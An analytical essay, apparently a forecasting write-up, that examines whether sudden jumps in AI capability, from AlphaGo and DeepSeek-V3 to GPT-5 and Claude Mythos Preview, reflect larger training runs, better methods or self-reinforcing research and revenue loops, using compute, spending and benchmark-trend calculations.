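Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the European Go champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015. The president of the British Go Association called it a "large, sudden jump in strength." Miles Brundage published *AlphaGo and AI Progress* in March 2016, the day before AlphaGo began its match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. He argued that people should count the hardware and effort behind the program before treating it as a break with earlier progress, and pointed out that hardware had played a critical role in its performance.

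Brundage was right that a chart of playing strength by date mixes the effects of better methods and bigger budgets. But DeepMind's results showed that AlphaGo played better with its new neural networks than without them. One network proposed promising moves and the other estimated who was winning. To separate these effects, someone would have had to run an older program on AlphaGo's hardware and put as much work into tuning it. AI Impacts described Go ratings, adjusted for hardware, as a particularly important case to investigate, but its published case studies do not include Go.

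AlphaGo beat Lee four games to one. In 2017, DeepMind reported that a successor, AlphaGo Zero, running on a single machine, had won all 100 games against the version that beat Lee. Playing at AlphaGo's level therefore didn't require a large amount of hardware during games. But AlphaGo Zero needed an enormous training run, so its success doesn't show that compute mattered less than Brundage thought.

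That training run also affected later estimates of how fast compute was growing. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* found that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold, or roughly tenfold each year. Ryan Carey (2018) warned that such growth would soon become unaffordable. Epoch AI's researchers later found that AlphaGo Zero and another successor, AlphaGo Master, used so much more compute than other models of their time that they distort the trend. Epoch's researchers estimated that, over a longer period, compute doubled about every six months, or grew about fourfold each year.

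An outlier like AlphaGo Zero can make later models harder to judge. Someone who accepted tenfold annual growth as normal would expect the largest run to use 100 times as much compute after two years, whereas fourfold annual growth gives only 16 times. If a developer then used 100 times as much, that amount would seem normal to them, and they might look elsewhere for the cause of the model's high score.

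### DeepSeek's low-cost model

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on V3, in January 2025. The main surprise was the low cost, which DeepSeek put at about $6 million for V3's final training run. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called V3 "an expected point on an ongoing cost reduction curve."

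Amodei estimated that the cost of reaching a given capability was falling about fourfold a year. The leading American models were about a year old by then, and he judged that V3 was behind them by a gap equivalent to a factor of two in cost. By these estimates, it would be entirely normal for V3 to cost an eighth as much to train as those models. He gave the training cost of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet only as "a few $10M's". If it was $30 million, V3 was 5 times cheaper, and if it was $50 million, about 8 times cheaper. Either way, V3 was no cheaper than his estimates predicted.

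Amodei published this calculation after V3 came out, and the factor of two was his own judgement. He also ran a competing company and was arguing for tighter controls on chip exports to China. But other estimates support him. The older estimate of algorithmic progress, 2.7 times a year, uses no models from after 2023, so V3 couldn't have influenced it. The expected saving would be about 5 times with that figure and 12 times with Ho and colleagues' sixfold figure.

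*Anthropic CEO*, a reply published on Hugging Face, objects that Amodei compared V3 with a later, improved version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If V3 matched the older version, there is no factor of two, and V3 should have been only about 4 times cheaper. It would then have been somewhat ahead of the trend, but not by enough to suggest a new one. The reply also suggests that open Chinese models might soon take the lead. That hasn't happened on the ECI, where the later record holders discussed so far (GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2) all come from American companies.

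A commenter on *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a LessWrong discussion of Amodei's essay, asks whether he played down R1-Zero. DeepSeek trained this version of R1 to reason by reinforcement learning alone, without first training it on worked examples. The team behind the ARC-AGI benchmark considered it significantly more important than R1. The criticism is fair because a falling cost curve can explain V3's price but not R1-Zero's training method. That method was part of the wider move to reasoning models, which led scores to rise faster over many releases.

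### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, used about ten times as much pre-training compute as GPT-4. The essay *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* compares its improvement over GPT-4 with a trend based on eight of Meta's Llama 3 models, which differ greatly in size but came out within eight months of one another. The improvement was at least as large as that trend predicts for ten times the compute.

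This result is less impressive than it sounds, because GPT-4.5 came out 23 months after GPT-4. If methods had become three to six times as efficient each year, the improvement in methods over that period should have been worth another 8 to 31 times the compute. A model that gained only what the extra compute would predict benefited surprisingly little from those two years of research. Alternatively, OpenAI's models may gain less from each increase in compute than Meta's do, in which case better methods would explain more of the improvement.

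GPT-4.5 also cost 15 times as much as GPT-4o per input token and 10 times as much per output token, according to the technical notes *GPT 4.5*. Josh You of Epoch AI says in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than one of Anthropic's smaller models.

GPT-5 followed in August 2025 and outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, yet it probably used less training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). The explanation is post-training, the stage after pre-training that includes reinforcement learning. Most developers had been using about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New reasoning techniques made post-training much more effective. The next table assumes that these techniques cut the necessary pre-training about tenfold, in line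 with Ho and Berg's estimate.

| Rough cost of the same performance | Pre-training | Post-training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the older methods, as in GPT-4.5 | $200 million | $2 million | $202 million |
| With reasoning techniques | $20 million | $2 million | $22 million |

These figures only illustrate the size of the saving, because OpenAI hasn't published its own, and they cover only the final training run. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5, counting experiments, because OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

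GPT-5 is the reverse of model E, the invented model that was nine points above the calendar trend but exactly on the input trend. GPT-5's ECI score of 150 was close to what the calendar trend since April 2024 would predict, but well above what its training compute would have predicted with older methods. An observer who looked only at release dates would have missed a considerable change in the relation between compute and capability. Public reactions were also misleading. *GPT-5 the reverse DeepSeek moment* argues that many people in Washington mistook GPT-5 for a failure, whereas R1 had received too much attention.

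Epoch AI also reports that most leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, while the compute used in the largest training runs grew fivefold a year. The growth accounting in the previous section applied the fivefold rate to the models that set records. If their compute grew only threefold in two and a half years, then at 10 points per tenfold increase, it contributed about 2 points a year instead of 7. That would leave about 13 of the 15 points a year to better methods and data, and to compute used for answering.

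Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs after GPT-5, because post-training compute was growing too fast to sustain for much more than a year. Scores kept rising at about the same rate in the meantime, and GPT-6 Astra was still on trend in September 2026.

### What these cases say about base rates

| Case | The jump | Proposed cause | Was its size predicted? | What happened next |
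|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great Eastern | 416 years, or 11 on a hyperbola | Iron hull and an oversized design | No | No larger ship for about 40 years |
| Nuclear weapons | About 7,000 years | Nuclear energy | No | Fast improvement, then a ceiling |
| AlphaGo | Sudden gain in strength at Go | New networks, hardware and effort | No | Much stronger successors |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Unusually low training cost | Steadily falling costs | Roughly, by earlier cost trends | American models kept the ECI record |
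| GPT-4.5 | Modest gain over GPT-4 | Ten times the pre-training compute | Roughly, by the Llama 3 trend | A better model with less compute |
| GPT-5 | Large for its compute, small for its date | More effective post-training | By date, but not by compute | Scores kept rising at a similar rate |

The "roughly" entries mean that someone could have made the prediction from earlier data. In both cases, people published the comparison only after the model came out.

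It isn't obvious how many of these jumps began a new trend. Nuclear weapons clearly did for a while, and the Great Eastern's iron hull was more influential than the ship's size. If we count three of the six, a 95% interval for the true share of jumps that begin a trend would run from 12% to 88%, even if the cases were a random sample.

These cases are far from a random sample, because people remember them for being surprising or important. *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* makes this point about the Great Eastern, which came to Nuño Sempere's attention because it was surprising. AI Impacts' larger collection has the same problem. AI Impacts also didn't compare jumps from unusually large investments with jumps from new methods, so the range of 16% to 70% can't show whether finding a large input makes a new trend less likely.

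Measuring how often unusually large inputs produce a jump would require counting every model that received them, whatever its score. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's training compute but, according to Epoch AI, didn't clearly outperform the best models from competing laboratories. A list of famous jumps leaves Behemoth out, so it overstates how often very large training runs produce jumps.

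## Whether unusually large inputs can be repeated

When a large training run explains a jump, the forecast for later models depends on whether the developer can keep increasing compute that quickly. Forecasters can't tell this from the first score, because a company that spends everything it has on one run would get the same score as a company starting a lasting expansion.

The next table shows both paths for a hypothetical developer. Each doubling of compute adds 3 points to its score, and better methods add 8 points a year. The developer normally quadruples its compute each year, so its score rises by 14 points. In year 1, it uses 16 times the previous year's compute instead of 4 times.

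| Year | Normal compute | Normal score | Burst compute | Burst score | Sustained compute | Sustained score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 150 | 1 | 150 | 1 | 150 |
| 1 | 4 | 164 | 16 | 170 | 16 | 170 |
| 2 | 16 | 178 | 16 | 178 | 256 | 190 |
| 3 | 64 | 192 | 64 | 192 | 4,096 | 210 |
| 4 | 256 | 206 | 256 | 206 | 65,536 | 230 |

Todd says in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that an unusually large run "brings future capabilities into the present". In the burst columns, the developer gains 6 extra points one year early and then only 8 points in year 2, which could look like progress running out. In the sustained columns, the calendar trend steepens from 14 points a year to 20. That is a regime change in the growth of inputs, although compute yields the same number of points throughout the table.

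According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dollar spent on AI chips buys 49% more performance each year. At that rate, if the first run cost $100 million, the year 4 run would cost about $5 billion on the normal schedule and $1.3 trillion on the sustained path. A smaller lasting increase, with compute growing sixfold a year instead of fourfold, would bring the year 4 run to $26 billion, but it would steepen the trend only from 14 points a year to just under 16.

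### Compute, money and electricity

Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows fivefold a year, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. The largest training run of known size is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers have disclosed little about their closed models since early 2025, so the available data can't show whether growth has sped up since then.

Spending is better documented. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the combined 2026 spending plans of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta at $720 billion to $740 billion, and its figures imply that the four spent about $250 billion in 2024. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that spending grew about 70% in 2025, which would put that year's total near $425 billion. The 2026 plans are about 70% higher again, so spending is growing very fast but at roughly the same rate as in 2025.

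Each year, 70% more spending and 49% more performance per dollar together give 2.5 times as much new computing power. That matches the growth since 2024 in Epoch AI's record of chips sold. In 2023, the growth was about sixfold.

Training compute can grow faster than the chip supply for a while, partly because developers train for longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* estimates that training runs lengthen by a factor of 1.4 each year and could last a full year by around 2029, with an uncertainty interval of 2026 to 2036. Epoch AI thinks runs longer than a year are unlikely under current conditions. Once runs stop lengthening, annual growth in training compute would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold unless developers added chips faster.

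Leading laboratories can also take a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's computing power was growing about fourfold a year and the world's about threefold. If the two companies started with 20% and kept growing at OpenAI's rate, they would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. To keep growing fourfold a year after that, they would need the whole industry to more than double its capital spending every year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, that would mean over $8 trillion in 2030.

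Electricity and construction set a slower pace. OpenAI's data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025. The company expects a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, capacity would grow 2.5-fold a year, compared with tripling in each of the previous two years. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. The largest known site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, and Meta expects its Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. The largest single site would then grow about 2.2-fold a year, though developers could also train one model across several sites.

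Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered computing capacity late. Oracle expects its capital spending to peak in its 2027 and 2028 financial years and then fall, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出* (2026). LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports a Bank of America estimate that the largest cloud companies could spend as much as $1.163 trillion in 2027, about $163 billion more than their operations would bring in. Even if that estimate covers only the same four companies, it implies growth of about 60%, a little slower than in 2026.

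These records make another few years of fast growth plausible, but they give little reason to expect the industry as a whole to speed up. A single developer could still rise above the trend by outbidding others for chips.

### Reinforcement learning catches up

Compute for reinforcement learning did grow much faster than total training compute. In mid-2025, developers still spent little on reinforcement learning compared with pre-training, according to SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*. They could therefore multiply it several times with little extra spending. Suppose a developer uses 100 units of compute for pre-training and 1 for reinforcement learning, then repeatedly increases the reinforcement learning compute tenfold.

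| Reinforcement learning | Total training compute | Increase in the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | |
| 10 | 110 | 9% |
| 100 | 200 | 82% |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 450% |

The first tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute adds little to total training compute, but the third requires more than five times the total. After that, reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the developer's whole training budget.

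In May 2025, Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* used this argument to forecast a slowdown. OpenAI's o3 had used ten times as much training compute as o1, released four months earlier, a figure that almost certainly referred to reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning took an estimated 6 × 10²³ FLOP, while the largest training runs used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Reinforcement learning would catch up in about 11 months if it started at R1's level and kept growing tenfold every four months, while the largest runs grew fourfold a year from 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI therefore expected the two to converge by 2026 and reinforcement learning to slow to about fourfold growth a year. It thought progress in reasoning models might slow too, but said better data or algorithms could keep it fast.

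A similar argument from early 2026 concerned METR's time horizon, which had been growing about tenfold a year since 2024, compared with a little over threefold a year before. If the catch-up in reinforcement learning caused the faster growth, the old rate should return in 2026 or 2027, but the extra gain would last. Two years of doubling every 3.5 months instead of every 7 would make horizons about ten times longer than they would otherwise have been, which is about two years of progress at the old rate.

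Developers rarely publish how they divide compute between pre-training and reinforcement learning, so there is little public evidence on whether reinforcement learning now uses as much as pre-training. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a marketing company's article, relays a statement by the coding company Cursor that it used more compute on reinforcement learning for Composer 1.5 than was used to pre-train the base model. This shows that such a split is possible, but Cursor's compute budget may be very different from OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

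The predicted slowdown in capability hasn't shown up so far. In Epoch AI's November 2026 figures, the ECI record has risen at a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. METR's measure can't show whether progress has slowed, because it is reliable only up to 16 hours and the newest models are beyond that. The second forecast also allows for a slowdown as late as 2027.

Reinforcement learning may still be growing quickly, or other inputs may have made up for its slowdown. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that 18 months of gains therefore came from post-training alone. It adds that OpenAI has since fixed its problems with pre-training. If so, OpenAI could scale up pre-training again just as growth in reinforcement learning slowed. Epoch AI could then have been right that reinforcement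 learning would slow, even though overall capability didn't.

### Buying more data

More reinforcement learning also requires more problems for models to practise on. Epoch AI warned that suitable problems are limited and that developers might struggle to find, write or generate enough varied ones. Dwarkesh (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, describes a supply chain of companies that build training environments for skills such as using a web browser or Excel.

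Spending on expert-written data and new environments can't grow as fast as compute for long if people do all the work. Chips get cheaper each year, but experts' hourly rates usually don't fall. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion a year on experts at $100 an hour, which pays for 5,000 people working full time. If it triples that budget every year, after four years it will be spending $81 billion a year and need about 400,000 experts.

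Large inputs may be easier to repeat if AI systems can make the training tasks. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) suggest in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that better filtering of pre-training data gives a one-time boost, whereas developers may be able to keep adding post-training data and automate much of the work. They found almost no figures on how much laboratories spend on data, so outsiders can't yet tell how fast this input is growing. Dwarkesh is more sceptical of the approach, and argues that developers wouldn't need to build in one skill after another if models could learn on the job as people do. On his view, an expensive set of new environments could raise scores on the skills it covers without making the next set cheaper.

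### Better models pay for larger inputs

So far, a developer's inputs have determined its models' capability, but capability also affects later inputs. Better models bring in revenue, which pays for compute, and they help researchers find better algorithms. A large run may therefore be part of a lasting increase in how fast inputs grow. If so, finding that run doesn't necessarily make this kind of regime change less likely.

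Tom Davidson's 2023 model, described on the blog Astral Codex Ten, includes both effects. Impressive AI systems attract investors, who pay for bigger training runs, while AI also does a growing share of the research. Spending on compute grows at its existing rate until a "wakeup time", when everyone recognises the importance of AI. It then grows as fast as weapons production in wartime or the chip industry in its fastest periods. Davidson guessed that the wakeup would happen around 2034, which the blog already considered much too late.

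Something like a wakeup happened in 2023, when the greater capability of ChatGPT and GPT-4 led to more investment. The computing power of new chips grew about sixfold in a year, but growth then slowed to 2.5-fold a year.

Revenue can now affect compute more directly. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and that its spending on compute reportedly doubled from about $3 billion in that quarter to $6 billion in the next. Todd calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Part of that acceleration comes from Anthropic's rising share of the total. Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold, so combined growth would have sped up even if neither company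 grew faster. Todd thinks Anthropic may slow down now that it can no longer grow by catching up with OpenAI.

### When a loop sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues work out how strong the research loop must be to keep accelerating without any growth in outside inputs, such as human researchers or training compute. They multiply three numbers:

return to research × research gain per ECI point × ECI points gained from efficiency > 1

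The return to research is the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. Both are estimated to triple each year, so the return is 1. Multiplying efficiency by e (about 2.7) adds 6.5 ECI points, or 15 points for every tenfold increase. The loop between AI capability and research productivity therefore sustains itself if each additional ECI point makes research at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, more productive.

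To compare this with actual progress, they use the 16-point ECI gain from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.8. In a survey of Anthropic staff, engineers estimated that AI made them about four times faster. Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold gain is 9% a point, which is below the threshold. The researchers think fourfold is very likely too high. Todd cites an estimate of 1.6 times by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which would give only 3% a point.

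The threshold also depends on uncertain numbers. Here is the same calculation with one assumption changed at a time.

| Assumption | Research gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues' values | 15% |
| A tenfold gain in efficiency adds 10 points, not 15 | 23% |
| Efficiency improves tenfold a year, not threefold | 7% |

They cite a recent estimate of tenfold improvement a year. If the estimate is right and research effort still triples, the 9% figure would be above the threshold. But research effort may be growing faster too, which would raise the threshold again. For example, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. In a note for METR (2026), two of the researchers call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

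These figures leave out the loop through revenue, which Cunningham and colleagues include in a longer version of the condition but haven't yet estimated. A rough calculation suggests that this loop matters. Leading AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year while the ECI record has risen by 14 points a year, so each point has come with about 8% more revenue. If better models caused all of that growth and companies spent the proceeds on training compute in proportion, the revenue loop would contribute about 0.5 to a total that must exceed 1 to meet the condition. The research loop contributes nearly 0.6 with the fourfold speed-up, which would bring the total to just over 1, and 0.2 with the 1.6-fold speed-up, which would bring it to about 0.7.

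This is a generous estimate for the revenue loop, because companies also gain revenue by finding new customers for existing models. Investors also fund most of the companies' spending, which depends on what those investors expect. But the calculation leaves out revenue spent on data or research compute.

### How quickly the loops can act

A loop strong enough to sustain itself can still take years to complete one cycle. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that this delay, which it calls generation time, largely determines how explosive growth can be. Cunningham and colleagues focus on the research loop partly because they expect the larger economic loops to be slower.

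The time it takes to build data centres is a strong objection to explaining a sudden jump by a revenue loop. If a model released in January earns a lot of money, its developer can't use that money to build a gigawatt data centre in time for another model in April. The compute for the April model mostly comes from orders placed long before January, perhaps because an earlier model sold well. A revenue loop should therefore show up mainly as faster growth over several years.

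The software loop, in which AI improves AI software, has no construction delay. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, consider a case where AI fully automates AI research while the amount of hardware stays fixed. They think software could improve fast enough to overcome diminishing returns and make progress accelerate. But they also note that fixed hardware limits how many experiments researchers can run at once, and that each new model may take months to train. More efficient algorithms could shorten both, though today's AI systems are still far from automating all the research.

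Developers can sometimes get more compute quickly by renting an existing data centre. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, which has the computing power of about 300,000 H100 chips. Anthropic's total compute at the end of 2025 was probably equivalent to a little over a million H100s. It agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, more than it had spent on all its compute in 2025. Few data centres the size of Colossus 1 are available to rent at short notice.

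A laboratory can also enlarge its final training run with compute it already has. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research and development compute for final training runs in 2024, and the rest mostly for experiments. A laboratory with that split could triple its final run by moving 20% of its compute away from experiments. At 10 points per tenfold increase, this would add about 5 points to the model's score within months. The laboratory could then triple the run again by moving another 60%, but that would leave only 10% for the experiments that improve its methods.

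## Claude Mythos Preview judged from public evidence

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, two months after releasing Claude Opus 4.6. It gave access only to selected partners because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic also published a chart that put Mythos Preview well above the trend of its earlier models, but not the training compute, so outsiders had to look for the cause of the jump in prices, public benchmarks and guesses about data centres.

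### How steep the bend was

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview measures the change with a two-piece linear fit to the AECI scores of Anthropic's record-setting models. One model is the breakpoint, and the slope ratio is the slope after it divided by the slope before it. Anthropic tried each of the three models before Mythos Preview as the breakpoint and got ratios from 1.86 to about 4.3. *Over eight months of progress in two* gives the slopes at both ends of that range.

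| Breakpoint | Earlier slope (points a year) | Later slope (points a year) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The earlier slopes are almost the same, so the difference comes from the later ones. With the break at Opus 4.6, the later line covers only Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, which came out 61 days apart. With the break at Opus 4.5, the same jump is spread over more than four months, so the later line is much less steep.

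A slope measured over 61 days also depends heavily on the exact dates. In a comment under his essay *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt estimated from Anthropic's chart that Opus 4.6 scored about 152.6 and Mythos Preview 161.0. Those scores give a slope of about 50 points a year and a ratio of 3.2, somewhat below Anthropic's figure. If Anthropic had announced the same model a month later, the ratio would have been 2.1.

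*How good is Mythos?*, an analysis from May 2026, raises the related problem that a developer can make a model look further ahead of the trend than it is by announcing it early. People usually date a model from its public release, but they dated Mythos Preview from its system card because the public couldn't use it. OpenAI had similarly shown o3's results months before releasing it.

The score is uncertain too. Most of Anthropic's benchmarks are too easy to measure Mythos Preview's capability precisely. Anthropic considers the choice of benchmarks its greatest uncertainty, since a different reasonable selection could raise or lower the score. It also refitted the index at each past release date, using only the data available then, to check whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend when it came out. Epoch AI, which developed the original test, notes that the test assumes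 a single breakpoint, while real accelerations may be more gradual.

### Anthropic's explanation

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that compresses two years of progress into one, so the company had to consider whether its own models had caused the bend. It concluded that they hadn't. The people involved confirmed in interviews that they had made the advances without significant help from the models available at the time. Anthropic called this its most direct evidence, but also the hardest to substantiate publicly because the details were sensitive. It gave external reviewers more detail.

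The dates fit this account. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February and gave its staff an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, so most of the research behind Mythos Preview probably came before Opus 4.6. Anthropic's researchers gave a median estimate in February that Opus 4.6 made them about twice as productive, and Todd considers even that too little to explain the jump.

Anthropic thinks that doubling the pace of progress would take a gain in researcher productivity roughly ten times the fourfold gain its staff reported for Mythos Preview, because new ideas also need compute for testing. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this, with a guess that making researchers about five times faster would be enough. The twofold gain from Opus 4.6 is well below both figures.

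Anthropic also investigated several early claims that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution by itself. The contributions were real, but smaller than they first seemed, or of a different kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic acknowledges a selection bias, since it mostly investigated claims of success and could have missed contributions nobody had noticed.

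The interviews have limits too, since they cover only the gains that Anthropic could identify, and the company didn't say how much of the jump those gains explain. The researchers were also judging their own work and may have wanted credit for the advance. But Todd cites a METR study in which software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI had sped them up. If Anthropic's researchers made the same mistake, their report of little help from AI is more believable.

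If Anthropic is right that the jump didn't come from AI speeding up AI research, it could still be another kind of regime change. Human researchers invented the Transformer and reasoning models, for example, and both changed how much capability developers could get from later increases in compute. Without knowing what the new advance was, outsiders can't tell whether it raised one model's score, shifted the trend line up or made the line steeper. Human research could also have made a much larger model worth training, in which case the jump would have required both the new method and the extra compute.

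### The case for an unusually large run

Todd suggests that Anthropic may have made an unusually large increase in training compute, one it couldn't keep repeating. His evidence is that Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use, which suggests a model about five times larger. Beren (2026), in *Thoughts On Claude Mythos*, guesses that Mythos Preview was the first of a new generation of models with more than 10 trillion parameters, which new chips made practical. Beren has no inside information and calls the idea highly speculative.

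Greenblatt had attributed the new model's abilities largely to bigger or better pre-training before Anthropic announced it. He first guessed that Mythos had used about 10²⁷ FLOP, then lowered this to 5 × 10²⁶. For the second estimate, he assumed that Anthropic used a third of a data centre with about 500,000 Amazon chips for three months. At full speed, the whole site could perform about 1.7 × 10²⁷ operations a month, and he assumed that training used 30% of the chips' theoretical speed:

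1.7 × 10²⁷ × 3 × 1/3 × 0.3 ≈ 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP

A commenter on his post started from the electrical power available to a large laboratory and got 1.3 × 10²⁷. Neither calculation uses the model's score, so neither is circular. But both estimate how much compute Anthropic could have used, which may be more than it did use.

*Over eight months of progress in two* objects that 10²⁷ FLOP is about what the industry's long-term compute trend predicts. Grok 4 had already used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025. But Anthropic's chart compares Mythos Preview only with the company's own earlier models, and a run could be ordinary for the industry but unusually large for Anthropic. The essay calls this possible but reports finding no reliable compute estimates for Anthropic's recent models.

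Even without those estimates, we can calculate how large the run would have had to be. According to figures from Anthropic's system card for its next model, Mythos Preview was 5.8 AECI points above a line that rose by 13.6 points a year. That is 0.43 years of progress, or about five months. Using the earlier conversion, with compute growing fivefold and efficiency threefold a year, the extra compute needed is 0.43 years of growth:

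15^0.43 ≈ 3.2 times the compute expected for the date

If efficiency improves sixfold a year, effective compute grows 30-fold and the answer is 30^0.43, or about 4.3 times. The next table shows how these results change if the model was really two points closer to or further from the line.

| Points above the line | Compute needed if efficiency grows threefold a year | Compute needed if efficiency grows sixfold a year |
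|---|---|---|
| 3.8 | 2.1 times | 2.6 times |
| 5.8 | 3.2 times | 4.3 times |
| 7.8 | 4.7 times | 7.0 times |

The calculation assumes that Anthropic's methods improved at their usual rate, that the whole surplus came from training compute, and that Anthropic's compute had been growing as fast as the industry's. If Anthropic's compute had grown only threefold a year, and efficiency had also grown threefold, the run would have needed 2.6 times the expected compute.

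This calculation also takes the yield of compute from the trend itself, but we can instead estimate it from the two Llama results. If a tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points, a value between those results, 5.8 points would take 3.8 times the compute. This treats AECI points and ECI points as the same size, which is only roughly true.

To compare these results with the price, we need to allow for the two months between the models. Opus 4.6 was close to the line, and training compute that grows fivefold a year increases by about 30% in two months. Mythos Preview would therefore have needed about 4.2 to 5.6 times the training compute of Opus 4.6. Its price is five times that of Opus 4.6, which is in the middle of that range.

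This agreement supports the large-run explanation, but price is a rough guide to training compute. A model with five times as many parameters takes five times the compute to train on the same amount of data, but 25 times if the developer also uses five times as much data. Training with 25 times the compute of Opus 4.6 should have added about 16 points, by the same conversion with threefold efficiency growth, which is roughly twice the actual gain. The price may also include a bigger profit margin or the cost of running the model on poorly suited chips, in which case the model may be much less than five times as large.

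In the earlier worked example, a jump put the probability of a regime change at 35%, and confirming a large run lowered it to 15%. A high price doesn't confirm a large run, but if such a price were four times as likely after a large run as without one, it would lower the probability from 35% to 22%. The starting numbers were invented, but they show why the price deserves some weight even though nobody outside Anthropic has confirmed the run.

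Anthropic could make a much better test possible by disclosing the training compute for both models. The explanation requires Opus 4.6 to have used about 10²⁶ FLOP if Mythos Preview used 5 × 10²⁶, or between 2.3 × 10²⁶ and 3.1 × 10²⁶ if Mythos Preview used 1.3 × 10²⁷. If Opus 4.6 used nearly as much compute as Mythos Preview, training compute could explain very little of the jump.

The scores give only mixed support to the idea that a larger pre-trained model explains the jump. A larger model should know more, and Mythos Preview scored 56.8% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, without searching the web, up from the previous record of 46.4%. But it set no record on SimpleQA Verified, another difficult question-answering test. Longer answers don't seem to be the main cause of the jump. On BrowseComp, which tests how well a model finds obscure facts online, Mythos Preview beat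 Opus 4.6 with about a fifth as many tokens.

### Much closer to the trend on public benchmarks

The jump looks much smaller when outsiders compare Mythos Preview with models from all companies. *How good is Mythos?* estimates the model's ECI score in three ways.

| Measure | Score | Months ahead of trend | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own index, Anthropic models only | about 161 | 5 to 7 | |
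| ECI, from the public benchmarks that Epoch AI uses | 160.35 | 1 | −1 to 3.7 |
| ECI, with a better coding test and a few others added | 161.5 | 2 | 0.3 to 4.5 |
| ECI, converted from Anthropic's index | 161 | 1.6 | −1 to 4 |

The first and last rows aren't independent, because both use Anthropic's scores. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, published a similar conversion, which put Mythos Preview on the industry's trend. Todd heard that Naam's figure of about 161 was probably slightly high, because Anthropic had set its scale using the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

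One explanation for the difference is that Anthropic was catching up. Here is a line that starts at GPT-5's score of 150 in August 2025 and rises by 14 points a year, Epoch AI's figure for how fast the ECI record has risen since September 2024.

| | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| ECI score | 155.2 | about 161 |
| Line on its release or announcement date | 157.0 | 159.3 |
| Gap | −1.8 | +1.7 |

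About half of Mythos Preview's gain relative to this line only brought Anthropic level with its competitors. Mythos Preview should therefore change a forecast of the best model in the world less than a forecast of Anthropic's next model.

Anthropic still had to do something different to close the gap in two months, possibly a larger training run. If earlier Claude models scored low on the ECI because the ECI's benchmarks didn't suit them, Mythos Preview probably had the same disadvantage. Its higher score would then reflect a real change for Anthropic, even though it was ordinary for the industry.

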